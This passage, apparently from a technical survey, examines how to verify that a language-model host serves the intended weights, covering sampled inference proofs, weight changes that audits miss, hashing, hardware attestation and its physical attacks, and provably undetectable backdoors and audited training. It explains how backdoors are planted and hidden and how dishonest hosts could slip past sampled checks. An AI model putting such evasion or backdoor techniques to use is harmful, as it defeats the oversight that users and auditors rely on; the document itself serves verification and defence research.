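Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. It therefore suits open-weight models, for which anyone can recompute the commitment from the published file. But an auditor with the weights and a suitable GPU can instead replay the computation, which takes about a fiftieth of the compute of a proof. Because the arithmetic is exact, the replay gives identical numbers on any hardware. Sable is more useful when many people without GPUs want to check the same reply, or when someone may need to check it years later.

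### Proving samples of the native computation

FlashProve-Next, by contrast, leaves the served model unchanged. Despite the name, its author, Song, is an independent researcher. The host publishes a commitment to the weights it actually uses, together with its number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule and error limits. While the normal serving software runs, added code copies the activations that pass between steps into a log. After the reply is finished, the host commits to this log and then proves a random sample of the steps.

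For each sampled step, the proof computes a reference result from the logged inputs and shows that the logged output is within a set limit of it. If the reference result is 1.000 and the limit is 0.004, a logged output of 1.003 passes and one of 1.020 fails. Rounding errors from earlier layers don't accumulate, because every check starts from the values the host's own software produced. The limits come from a mathematical analysis of how each operation rounds.

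Yao and colleagues' per-operator limits work similarly, but their verifier sees the numbers, whereas here the comparison takes place inside a zero-knowledge proof. Both methods let a malicious host shift values within the limits.

In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication or 1.96 million rows from other operations fell outside the limits. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the method meets Song's target, which is for an honest host to fail on at most about one reply in a million. A proof contains hundreds of checks, so an honest host could fail on one reply in several thousand and still show no failures in 3.8 million checks. Meeting the target therefore depends on whether the hardware and software obey the mathematical limits.

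### Why 105 samples

If a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, weighted by the compute each part takes, $k$ random samples all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$, as in an audit of whole runs.

A hash of the host's commitment determines the samples, so a dishonest host can retry. Song assumes that it might do so up to $2^{64}$ times over the life of the service, about 18 billion billion attempts. The chance that any of them succeeds should be at most $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion:

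$$2^{64}\,(1-\sigma)^k \le 2^{-40}$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$, the left side is $2^{64-k}$, so $k$ has to be at least 104. Song uses 105, which halves the permitted error again, probably to leave room for other ways in which the proof could fail. The general formula is then

$$k \ge \frac{105}{\log_2\!\big(1/(1-\sigma)\big)}$$

It gives 205 samples for a threshold of 30%, 327 for 20% and 691 for 10%, the same numbers that Song publishes. The samples come from three pools, so the default proof contains 315 in total.

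An outside party can also supply the randomness after the host has committed, which gives the host far fewer chances to retry. For this setting, Song allows $2^{30}$ attempts and an error of $2^{-20}$. The same calculation gives 30 + 20 + 1 = 51 samples per pool, or 153 in total.

### What the thresholds permit

These numbers guarantee detection only if the share of the computation that is wrong reaches the threshold. With the default of 50%, Song acknowledges that a host could get just under half of the computation wrong in every reply and still pass. A lower threshold reduces the share that can be wrong without detection, but not to zero.

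Song chose 50% because the usual ways of saving money affect much more than half of the computation. Running a different model makes every step wrong. When Song quantized all the matrix multiplications, steps making up 68% of their computation fell outside the limits, or 100% under an accounting rule that also includes connected steps, so a host that quantized everything would have no realistic chance of passing.

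A host can skip some computation and stay within the limits at any threshold. Attention gives many earlier tokens almost no weight, and leaving them out can change the result by less than ordinary rounding does. A host that knew exactly which tokens to ignore could save 12 to 15% of the computation on a text of about 4,000 tokens and 34 to 55% on texts of 16,000 to 32,000. Logging one more value per attention step reduced these savings to 6 to 8% and 19 to 37%. Song also concedes that a host could save a large share of the work by designing its tampering to pass the system's checks, and excludes such attacks from the guarantee.

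*Seal, Then Sample* uses far fewer samples. For Llama 2 70B, it proves only three of the 161 chunks between the first and the last, so a host that altered one of those 161 would have about a 2% chance of being caught. The test with that model was a single run.

Song's own demonstrations are much smaller. With 153 samples, a proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds on a GPU. The proof was about 8 megabytes and took 10 milliseconds to check, and the check caught all 14 kinds of cheating that Song tried. Maverick has almost 700 times as many parameters as this model, and Song has not yet proved that the faster version of the system, which this test used, hides the weights. Song ran Qwen3-4B only in a reduced development setting. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the system proved only part of the computation and did not hide the relevant weights.

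## Weight changes that the log misses, and direct checks on the weights

A log records what the weights did to particular inputs. Even if a verifier replays a thousand runs and every activation matches, the host's weights may still differ from the reference. A change might have no effect on the checked inputs, perhaps because it acts only on rare ones, or its effect might be smaller than the tolerance. The host might also use the changed weights only in runs that nobody checks.

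### Changes with no effect on the checked inputs

Most weights belong to matrices. A layer multiplies each matrix by a list of activations $x$. Suppose the reference contains the matrix $W$ and the host uses $W'$:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

For $x$ = (1, 1), both matrices give (3, 7), so the log matches the replay exactly. For $x$ = (1, 0), $W$ gives (1, 3) and $W'$ gives (2, 3), which exposes the change.

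The two results always differ by $\Delta W x$, where $\Delta W = W' - W$. Here

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W x=\begin{pmatrix}x_1-x_2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

so the change has no effect whenever the two activations are equal. If $\Delta W x = 0$ for every logged $x$, the logs are identical, and even a comparison with no tolerance cannot tell the matrices apart.

A verifier can catch more changes by checking more inputs. Any change to the matrix alters the output for at least one of (1, 1) and (1, 0), so a verifier who checks both can be sure that the matrix is right. For a matrix with 4,096 columns, the verifier needs 4,096 independent inputs. Each token supplies one, so a few long replies contain enough tokens. But activations tend to vary much more in some directions than in others, and rounding can hide a change that only has an effect along a direction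 where they stay close to zero.

Some weights play no part in a run. The table that turns input tokens into lists of numbers has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so a text of 500 tokens uses at most 500 of the 128,256 rows in a Llama 3 model. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes a similar effect inside a network. A neuron, which computes one of a layer's activations, is inactive if its output is zero. The next layer multiplies that zero by weights of its own, and the result is zero whatever those weights are.

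In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights are unused for any one token. If the router sends no tokens to an expert during the logged runs, the host could have changed that expert's weights completely without affecting the log. If an expert handles one token in 10,000, a 500-token reply has about a 5% chance of using it. Random audits of many replies will reach most experts, but may rarely reach one that specialises in an uncommon language.

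A log also misses changes to weights that the model uses after the logged layer. Ong and colleagues take their fingerprints from the final layer's activations, which the model then multiplies by one more matrix to get the logits. In Llama 3.1 8B, that matrix has about 525 million weights. If the host changed only those, a replay of the same text would reproduce the logged activations, even though the model would choose different tokens. A seeded check on the tokens can detect this, because it uses logits from the reference.

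### Changes smaller than the tolerance

A small change to the weights can alter the logged values by less than the margin that the verifier allows for rounding. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further on new examples, usually moves each weight only slightly. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that these slight updates are significantly harder to detect than a switch to a different model, and they leave the problem to future research.

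TOPLOC's limits for BF16 are loose enough to miss a change to the weights that raises each of the 128 largest activations by 1%. Such a change would shift the activations' mantissas by one to three units, while the limits allow a mean difference of up to 10. It would also push roughly two of the 128 exponents to the next value, while the limits allow 38 to differ.

However, fine-tuning rarely affects all inputs equally. If a model is fine-tuned to recommend one brand of running shoe, its activations may change a lot for questions about shoes and hardly at all for questions about history. A verifier who checks only the history questions sees differences that look like rounding error.

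Baser and colleagues list low-rank edits among the changes that TOPLOC misses. The effect of a low-rank edit depends on only a few directions in the input. The change from $W$ to $W'$ has rank one because its effect depends only on the difference between the two activations. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the effect of a rank-8 edit depends on only eight independent directions.

With exact replay, the verifier needs no error margin and can reject a difference of a single bit. A tiny change to the weights might still leave every rounded number in a run the same, but then the reply would be the same too.

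### Changes that act only on rare inputs

A backdoor may leave ordinary replies almost untouched until its trigger appears. Suppose one request in a million contains the trigger, and the verifier audits 10,000 requests at random. The chance that the audits include at least one with the trigger is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

So the verifier will probably find nothing. After 10,000 clean audits, it can still conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of the runs contained a change that replay could detect.

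A verifier that checks every run doesn't depend on luck to replay the ones that contain the trigger. If the reference has no backdoor, its activations on those runs will differ from the host's, and the verifier will also have the triggering inputs. Checking every run adds roughly 20 to 33% to the computing time if prefill is three to five times as fast as decode.

Even then, the verifier finds the backdoor only when someone uses it. If the replay happens an hour after the reply, a program may already have carried out a harmful command. And a year of matching runs does not rule out a backdoor in the weights, since perhaps nobody has sent the trigger yet.

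### Changes between audited runs

A host could keep two sets of weights and use the altered set only when it expects no audit. This fails if the verifier picks runs at random after the host has committed to its logs, but it can work if the draw excludes some runs. A busy service keeps copies of the weights on many machines. If one of 200 equally busy machines has altered weights, 300 audits drawn at random from the whole service have about a 78% chance of including at least one of its runs. If the verifier audited only the other 199 machines, it would never find the altered weights.

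*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a host that has to keep its cheating secret is much easier to defend against than an openly hostile one, because random sampling needs to catch it only once. But the post also points out that a mismatch alone doesn't show what caused it. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case. If the host has restored the original weights before anyone investigates, the verifier may be unable to tell sabotage from a fault.

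### What proofs of inference add

A cryptographic proof tied to committed weights protects replies from all four kinds of change, but only if the host proves every reply in full and the proof allows no tolerance. If the host served replies from altered weights and used the original weights for the proofs, it could prove only the replies that the original weights would also have produced.

Proving only a random sample would usually miss a rare trigger, and a proof with a tolerance, like Song's, could miss small changes to the weights. Proofs also don't show which weights are in the host's memory, so an altered expert could remain there unused for months while every proof was valid.

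### Hashing the file

To find a change before it affects a reply, the verifier has to check the weights directly. Unlike activations, stored weights do not vary between honest machines, so the verifier can compare ordinary hashes without allowing for small differences. Changing one bit in a 140-gigabyte file changes its hash, even if that bit affects only one request in a million or none.

*BadEngram* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models, includes a tool for detecting changes to a model's files. The developer hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes. Before loading the model, the tool checks the signature, hashes the files again and rejects the model if any file has changed, is missing or is not on the list. In a test on a full-size model, the tool accepted the original, rejected an altered copy and identified exactly the six blocks of weights that differed.

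Hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes, and hashing one approaching a terabyte takes more than ten, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025). The paper proposes hashing on the GPU and arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, so that after an update the host only has to rehash the parts that changed.

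The list must also cover everything that affects the model's computation. Developers often adapt a model by adding a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, without changing the original file, so the file's hash stays the same although the model behaves differently. For example, a hash of the main weights would not have revealed any extra weights that the silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5 used. A legitimate change such as quantizing the model does change the hash, so someone has to hash and sign the new version.

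The main weakness is that the host usually computes the hash. He and colleagues point out that a dishonest cloud provider can show the customer the original file, or its hash, while serving an altered model. Hashing therefore protects an honest host from a corrupted download or an intruder who edits stored files. A customer who distrusts the host can conclude from a correct hash at most that the host has a copy of the right file.

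### Measuring what is in memory

Even an honest host may run different weights from the ones it hashed. It typically checks the file on the main processor and then copies the weights to the GPU. An intruder could change them during or after the copy. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Spoczynski and Melara propose narrowing this gap by hashing the weights in GPU memory, where the model uses them.

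The host could repeat this check while the model runs. Spoczynski and Melara give an example command that does so every 30 seconds. They put the speed of GPU memory at a terabyte per second or more. At one terabyte per second, reading 140 gigabytes takes about 0.14 seconds, though hashing the data may take longer. An intruder could still change the weights just after one check and restore them before the next.

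The verifier also has to know what the memory should contain. Serving software often merges matrices, converts number formats and divides the weights among several GPUs, so a hash of the memory will not match a hash of the weight file. The verifier has to repeat those steps on its own copy to compute the expected hash.

*SILK* (2026) proposes checking the weights every time the chip reads them, which nearly eliminates the gap between checking the weights and using them. The design embeds short authentication codes in the quantized numbers and holds back each result until it has checked all the data that went into it. For a model with half a billion parameters, this added 0.41% to the time needed to read all the weights and compute with them, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design. But it needs extra circuits in the chip, so existing GPUs could not use it. It also protects only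 against tampering with memory, so it would not stop a dishonest host from loading the wrong weights in the first place.

### Hardware attestation

A customer who doubts the host's measurements may trust a report signed by the hardware. The host runs its software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the machine whose memory the hardware encrypts. Even the machine's main operating system is not supposed to be able to read or change what is inside. In a process called attestation, the hardware hashes the software when it starts and signs the hash with a key that the customer can trace to the manufacturer.

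A language model needs protection on both the main processor and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the customer checks one report from an Intel processor about the software and another from the GPU. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after both reports pass. The weights, prompts and activations stay protected in both memories and on the connection between them. *C8s* (2026), a paper on running such protected software on many machines, notes that trust in this arrangement starts with the main processor. A GPU's report is therefore of little use if the processor's attestation is unreliable.

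Software attestation does not necessarily cover the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the TEE starts a general program that can load many models. The program proves its identity to a separate key server, receives a key and uses it to decrypt the weights. The hardware measures the program before the weights arrive, so the hardware's report would be the same whichever model was loaded. To cover the weights, the program would have to hash them after decryption and include that hash in a signed report, or reject weights that do not match a hash in its own code.

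This design suits a developer who wants a cloud company to run its model without seeing the weights. It is less useful to an auditor who distrusts the developer, because the developer can encrypt any weights it chooses. The auditor also has to know what the measured program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the source code and compile it themselves. If they all get the same file, its hash identifies a program they have inspected.

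If the program in the TEE hashes the weights, attestation can cover all four kinds of change, because the hash does not depend on the inputs. The TEE then protects the weights between the check and their use. Attestation can also stop the host from sending a customer's request to another machine with different weights. The signed report includes an encryption key, and only the program in the TEE can read a request that the customer encrypts with that key.

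### Trusting the chip maker and the building

All of this requires trusting the manufacturer. If someone steals its signing keys or the chip has a flaw, false reports will look genuine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that someone could tamper with the hardware before it reaches the data centre. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of large models, assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works correctly and excludes physical attacks.

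Physical attacks on TEEs have become cheap. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device that observes the data passing between a server's processor and its memory for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They extracted a secret attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system still rated as fully trusted. With that key they could sign reports for unprotected software, and they passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work outside a TEE. A host with such a key could claim to be running any weights.

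The attack exploits the way these processors encrypt memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, and fixing this requires new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for their TEEs.

*TEE Anchor* notes that an attacker has to install a device in the machine, which is harder in a well-guarded data centre. That helps a customer who trusts the cloud company's guards and is worried about intruders or the developer renting the machines, but not one who distrusts the building's owner. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now plan to accept only processors known to be in secure locations, so the verifier has to trust whoever vouches for the location.

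### Test inputs that react to changed weights

A check by He and colleagues lets customers detect changes to a model they have uploaded to a cloud, even if they can then only send it inputs and read its outputs. The customer looks for inputs whose outputs change as much as possible when the weights change, and records the original model's answers to them. If the cloud's answers differ from these, someone has changed the model.

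They measure an input's sensitivity by how quickly the outputs $f$ respond to small changes in all the weights $W$ under consideration:

$$S(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_F^2$$

$S$ is the sum, over every output and every weight, of the squared rate at which that output changes with that weight. The customer starts with an ordinary picture and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise $S$. The picture must still look ordinary, or the host could recognise the test and answer it with the original model.

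An input with high sensitivity can still fail to expose a particular change. For the two-by-two matrix above, $S$ equals twice the sum of the squared inputs, which is 4 for (1, 1) and 2 for (1, 0), but only (1, 0) exposes the swapped weights. The measure works well on average for changes in random directions, but the effects of a specific change can cancel out.

He and colleagues therefore use several pictures. They produce 100 candidates, pick the one that activates the most neurons, and then repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In one face recogniser, ten pictures activated 3,296 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. Small changes to the weights attached to the other 800 neurons could still have gone unnoticed.

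They tested the method on image classifiers and compared only the top label, which is the least informative kind of answer. The table gives the share of trials in which at least one test picture exposed the change:

| Change | One picture | Two pictures | Five pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as various other signs | 87.7% | 99.97% | 100% |
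| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Weights cut from 32 bits to 8 | 50.3% | 84.7% | 99.1% |

Ordinary pictures did far worse. Only 10.6% of trials with two ordinary pictures exposed the change that made the classifier misread stop signs as various other signs. When the service returned its top three labels instead of one, a single sensitive picture exposed every change in the table.

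The backdoor result is the most useful because the customer did not know the trigger. Random audits can catch a backdoor only when the rare triggering input appears, whereas these tests check for side effects of the changed weights on other inputs. They can also find changes that everyday requests don't reveal.

The reported percentages rest on narrow evidence. He and colleagues chose pictures that were sensitive to the weights of the last layer, because all the attacks they knew of changed that layer. An attack that changed only earlier layers might be harder to detect. They also report no false alarms because they assume that an unaltered model always gives the same answer to the same input. A language model may give different answers on different GPUs, and inputs chosen for their sensitivity to small changes in the weights may also be sensitive to rounding. Finding such inputs for a language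 model is also a different problem, because words are harder to adjust gradually than pixels.

The method also checks only the weights used to answer the tests, so it would miss a host that altered the weights only for another customer. He et al. explicitly exclude hosts that interfere with the computation while the model runs.

### Probing each layer

Testing layers separately gives the verifier more control over what each one receives. The Daily Upside's *Intel Patent Could Help Build Security Trust in Enterprise AI* describes an Intel patent application that takes this approach. Before deployment, the developer feeds the model inputs meant to "excite" its neurons and stores the outputs. After deployment, a program in a TEE feeds in the same inputs and compares the results with the stored outputs, layer by layer. According to the abstract of Intel's application *Methods and Apparatus to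 Verify the Integrity of a Model*, which appears to be the same one, the TEE first checks a security manifest to decide whether to load the model into memory.

Another patent, *Neural flow attestation* (2024), describes recording how a set of inputs flows through the neurons of each layer and comparing this with the deployed model. Patents describe designs and don't show how many alterations these methods would catch.

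A verifier who can feed numbers directly into a layer can choose random ones, as in Freivalds' test, instead of waiting for a prompt that produces useful activations. With (3, 5) as input, $W$ gives (13, 29) and $W'$ gives (11, 29). The verifier would miss this change only if the two random numbers were equal. The same test works for a matrix of any size, and it can check experts that the router almost never picks. In floating point the verifier still needs a tolerance, so very small changes could pass.

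Probing shows that the weights in memory were correct at the time of the test. For later runs, the verifier has to rely on the TEE to keep those weights in place and ensure that the model uses them. A host that can forge the TEE's reports can also forge the probe's result.

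## Weights that were altered before the reference was fixed

If someone altered the weights before the verifier copied them or the host committed to them, the altered model is the reference. A faithful run of that model passes every replay, hash check and cryptographic proof. Auditing more runs doesn't help, because there is no mismatch to find.

An intruder might replace the weight file in the developer's store before the verifier copies its reference from there. If the developer signs the file after the change, the signature will still be valid. An intruder or employee could also edit a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Training would then continue from the edited weights, and the finished model may keep the change.

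Attackers can plant a backdoor without access to the weights if they can influence the training data. They might publish web pages that pair a trigger phrase with a harmful reply and wait for a developer to collect them. The developer's ordinary training then installs the backdoor. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that a few data points can be enough.

A customer who pays a company to fine-tune a model has no clean copy of the result to compare it with, because the company makes the first copy. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of an education start-up that wants to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model to its own material. The company it hires could add misinformation to the data, plant a backdoor that promotes a political agenda, or stop training early to save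 money.

### Undetectable backdoors

Without a clean copy, the verifier can only examine the model itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models no practical examination will find a backdoor, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company keeps a secret key that it can use to change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

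Formally, the honest training procedure produces a model $h$ that answers 1 or −1. The dishonest procedure produces a model $\tilde h$ and a key $k$. A third procedure, Activate, uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a similar input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

$$x' = \text{Activate}(x, k), \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$ noticeably better than by guessing. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the examiner can see.

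The company can hide a backdoor in any model from an examiner who can only send inputs and read answers. It adds a small circuit that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. When the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the model's answer. Only someone with the secret signing key can produce a valid signature, so even an examiner who can query both the original and the altered model cannot find an input on which they differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

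An examiner who reads the weights may recognise the signature-checking circuit, because this construction is not designed to hide it, but they still could not produce a trigger.

Hiding a backdoor from someone who sees the architecture, all the weights and the training data is much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it is possible for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. One kind computes

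$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

where sgn gives 1 for a positive total and −1 for a negative one. An honest trainer draws the lists $g_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$ from data. A dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ so that adding the secret key to any input shifts every angle by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine.

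Suppose two terms have weights of 2 and 1 and angles of 0.1 and 0.3 turns. The total is 1.62 − 0.31 = 1.31, so the answer is 1. Adding the key changes the angles to 0.6 and 0.8 turns, so the total becomes −1.31 and the answer becomes −1.

An examiner would have to solve a problem at least as hard as certain lattice problems to tell the rigged lists from random ones. Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on the difficulty of those lattice problems. The other construction, for ReLU networks (which set negative numbers to zero), relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern in random data.

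In both constructions, the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that training ran correctly would therefore miss the backdoor unless it also covered how the trainer chose those numbers.

The backdoor in the cosine network uses the same key for every input, so anyone who sees one altered input and its original can subtract them to learn the key.

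### Stronger constructions and their limits

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a second weakness. For the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as those the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but its owner can't fool the model any better than others can.

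Their own construction works for deep networks, and it instead lets the trainer add the key to any input, which changes the input a lot but hardly changes the output. In a test on clothing pictures, the network's outputs for an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer together than its outputs for two ordinary pictures of ankle boots. Without the key, finding such a pair is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The honest and altered weights also follow almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help an examiner tell them apart.

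The theorem requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Developers normally train the first layer of a language model, so the theorem does not cover language models.

The results for language models have other drawbacks. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of hiding how a program works, to plant undetectable backdoors in arbitrary networks, including language models. But this obfuscation is still impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the proof requires the honest models to contain obfuscated programs too, so it does not cover normally trained models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes building cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. An examiner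 cannot work out the trigger, but someone who reads the weights may still detect that there is a backdoor.

These results show that if an examination finds no backdoor, that is only weak evidence that a skilled attacker didn't plant one, especially if the examiner can only send prompts. Whether an attacker could hide a practical backdoor in an ordinary language model from every examiner who has the weights remains unproven.

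### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The approach builds on a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 27 + 45 can pick a random number, say 60, and ask for 27 + 60, which is 87, and 45 − 60, which is 85 modulo 100. They then ask for 87 + 85 and get 72, the right answer. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The method works even if the program is wrong about 27 + 45, because the user doesn't ask for that sum directly.

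The method works because the structure of addition links the answer for one input to the answers for others. The 2024 paper proves similar results for models whose correct answers closely follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. The method needs no access to the weights and makes no assumptions about the attacker's model. But a language model's correct replies don't follow a simple formula of this kind, so the theorems don't protect language models.

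One simpler remedy, proposed in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, is to add random noise to the input several times and average the model's answers. This neutralises a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers it. However, an attacker who controls training can make the model wrong for every input near the original one, so that the average is wrong too.

A customer could also try to erase the backdoor by training the model a little further. The same paper shows how to convert any network into one that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A customer would probably notice that training had no effect, but might not know why.

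### Repeating the training

The alternative is to check how the weights came about. Training repeats one step many times. The trainer takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's error on them, and works out how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It then adjusts the weights slightly. If $S_{i-1}$ is the state of training before step $i$ and $x_i$ is the batch, the step is

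$$S_i = T_i(S_{i-1}, x_i)$$

An auditor with $S_{i-1}$ and $x_i$ can repeat the step and compare the result with the recorded $S_i$. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that the weights alone are not enough, because the state also includes the running averages used to adjust the weights, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data.

In the 2024 scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, an auditor repeats the entire training run. The trainer and the auditor each hash the weights at regular intervals and put the hashes in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they find the first disagreement by binary search, as in a dispute between two hosts, and a judge needs to repeat only the training interval where it occurred.

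This requires identical weights on different GPUs, even though rounding errors feed into all later steps. Srivastava and colleagues have both sides compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer, which usually removes the difference. Rounding fails to remove it when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

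The trainer logs whether it rounded up or down only when its result is close enough to a rounding boundary, because the auditor would introduce errors if it copied the direction every time. For example, if the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both should round to 2. The trainer rounds down to reach 2, but the auditor would get 1 if it also rounded down.

With this log, every pairing of three GPU types produced identical weights for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. GPT-2's log took about 20 megabytes per training step, although the auditor typically had to correct only about 20 roundings.

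A dishonest trainer could falsify some of the rounding directions. If $n$ results fall near a rounding boundary, it could choose among up to $2^n$ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer still could not install a backdoor of its choice, because every candidate comes from the agreed data and procedure, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

### Checking parts of a fine-tuning run

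Repeating everything at least doubles the computation, so newer systems check samples. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a fine-tuning run into blocks, such as four layers over eight training steps. The company records what enters and leaves each block and sends the customer hashes of these values. The customer later picks blocks, and a TEE on the company's side replays them, so the customer never sees the weights. The same system can check replies from the finished model. For a 14-billion-parameter model, recording added 8 to 14% to the response time.

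Replaying a block in the TEE is slow because it runs on an ordinary processor. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and processing 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps, which makes 128 blocks. At 48 seconds per block, checking them all one after another would take about 1.7 hours, while the run itself took 76 seconds. Customers would therefore check only a few at random and would usually miss a single altered block.

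Jin and colleagues allow for rounding differences. They found that planting a backdoor by changing the weights directly required changes far larger than these differences. However, they compared the whole change with the rounding error in a single block, and a patient company could spread the change over many blocks. Xia and colleagues therefore object to tolerances and require every bit to match.

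The ReplayAudit system needs matching hardware and gives the auditor access to the weights and the data. A test on a model with 7 billion parameters included two false reports and one skipped update in a run of 100 steps. The auditor picked ten steps at random and rejected the run when it reached step 35, where the trainer had reported an update of size zero and the replay gave 0.085. Separate checks targeting the other two planted faults also caught them.

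ReplayAudit also uses the trainer's reports of its error and update sizes to choose which steps to check. In two tests where some steps used four times the agreed learning rate, this cut auditing time by 49% and 67% compared with picking steps uniformly, using sample sizes meant to give both methods the same chance of picking an altered step. Auditing took 38% longer than with uniform picking when the alterations were skipped updates, which the reports did not reveal. Xia and colleagues chose the sample sizes knowing where the alterations were, which a real auditor would not know.

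### Checking training from the start

Fine-tuning begins with an existing model, and Jin and colleagues assume that the customer can trust that model's hash. If the model already contains a backdoor, a perfect audit shows only that the company fine-tuned it correctly.

Donaghy and colleagues therefore made the original training auditable. They trained Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, using RepOps, Verde's library of reproducible operations. They also kept the training data in the same order regardless of how many machines took part, and computed each random number directly from a seed and a position. Anyone can download the data and a checkpoint, repeat a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and expect identical bits. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so they plan to have many people check different steps, which verifies the whole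 run only if someone checks every step.

A developer that wants to keep its weights secret would need cryptographic proofs. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves each step of training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for a similar task, depending on the adapter's size. At 17 seconds, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about two days. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under a fifth of a second.

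*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well the finished model scores on an auditor's test texts, instead of proving every training step. The computation required doesn't depend on the length of training, but the proof doesn't show how the model got its weights. A backdoored model that scores well on the tests would pass.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving randomly chosen steps of the largest training runs. The developer would commit to the data, architecture and starting weights beforehand, and to intermediate results as training proceeds. Network taps would record the traffic between machines so that the developer could not invent a run. Nobody has built this system. The paper estimates that a working prototype would take about three years, and it lists 13 open problems. The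 design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning.

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues: repeat the whole run | 117 million parameters | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, plus the auditor's run |
| Jin and colleagues: replay random blocks | 14 billion | Training takes 14 to 32% longer at that size |
| Xia and colleagues: replay selected steps | 14 billion (7 billion for a full audit) | Training takes 13 to 50% longer at 7 billion |
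| *VeriLoRA*: prove each adapter step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds per step |
| Liang and colleagues: prove the final score | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations covered |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues: prove random steps | None | Estimated at 2 to 10% of training cost for a 405-billion-parameter model |

### What verified training leaves to trust

Even a complete and correct audit shows only that certain code turned certain data and starting weights into the finished model. Someone still has to judge whether that code, data and starting weights were sound.

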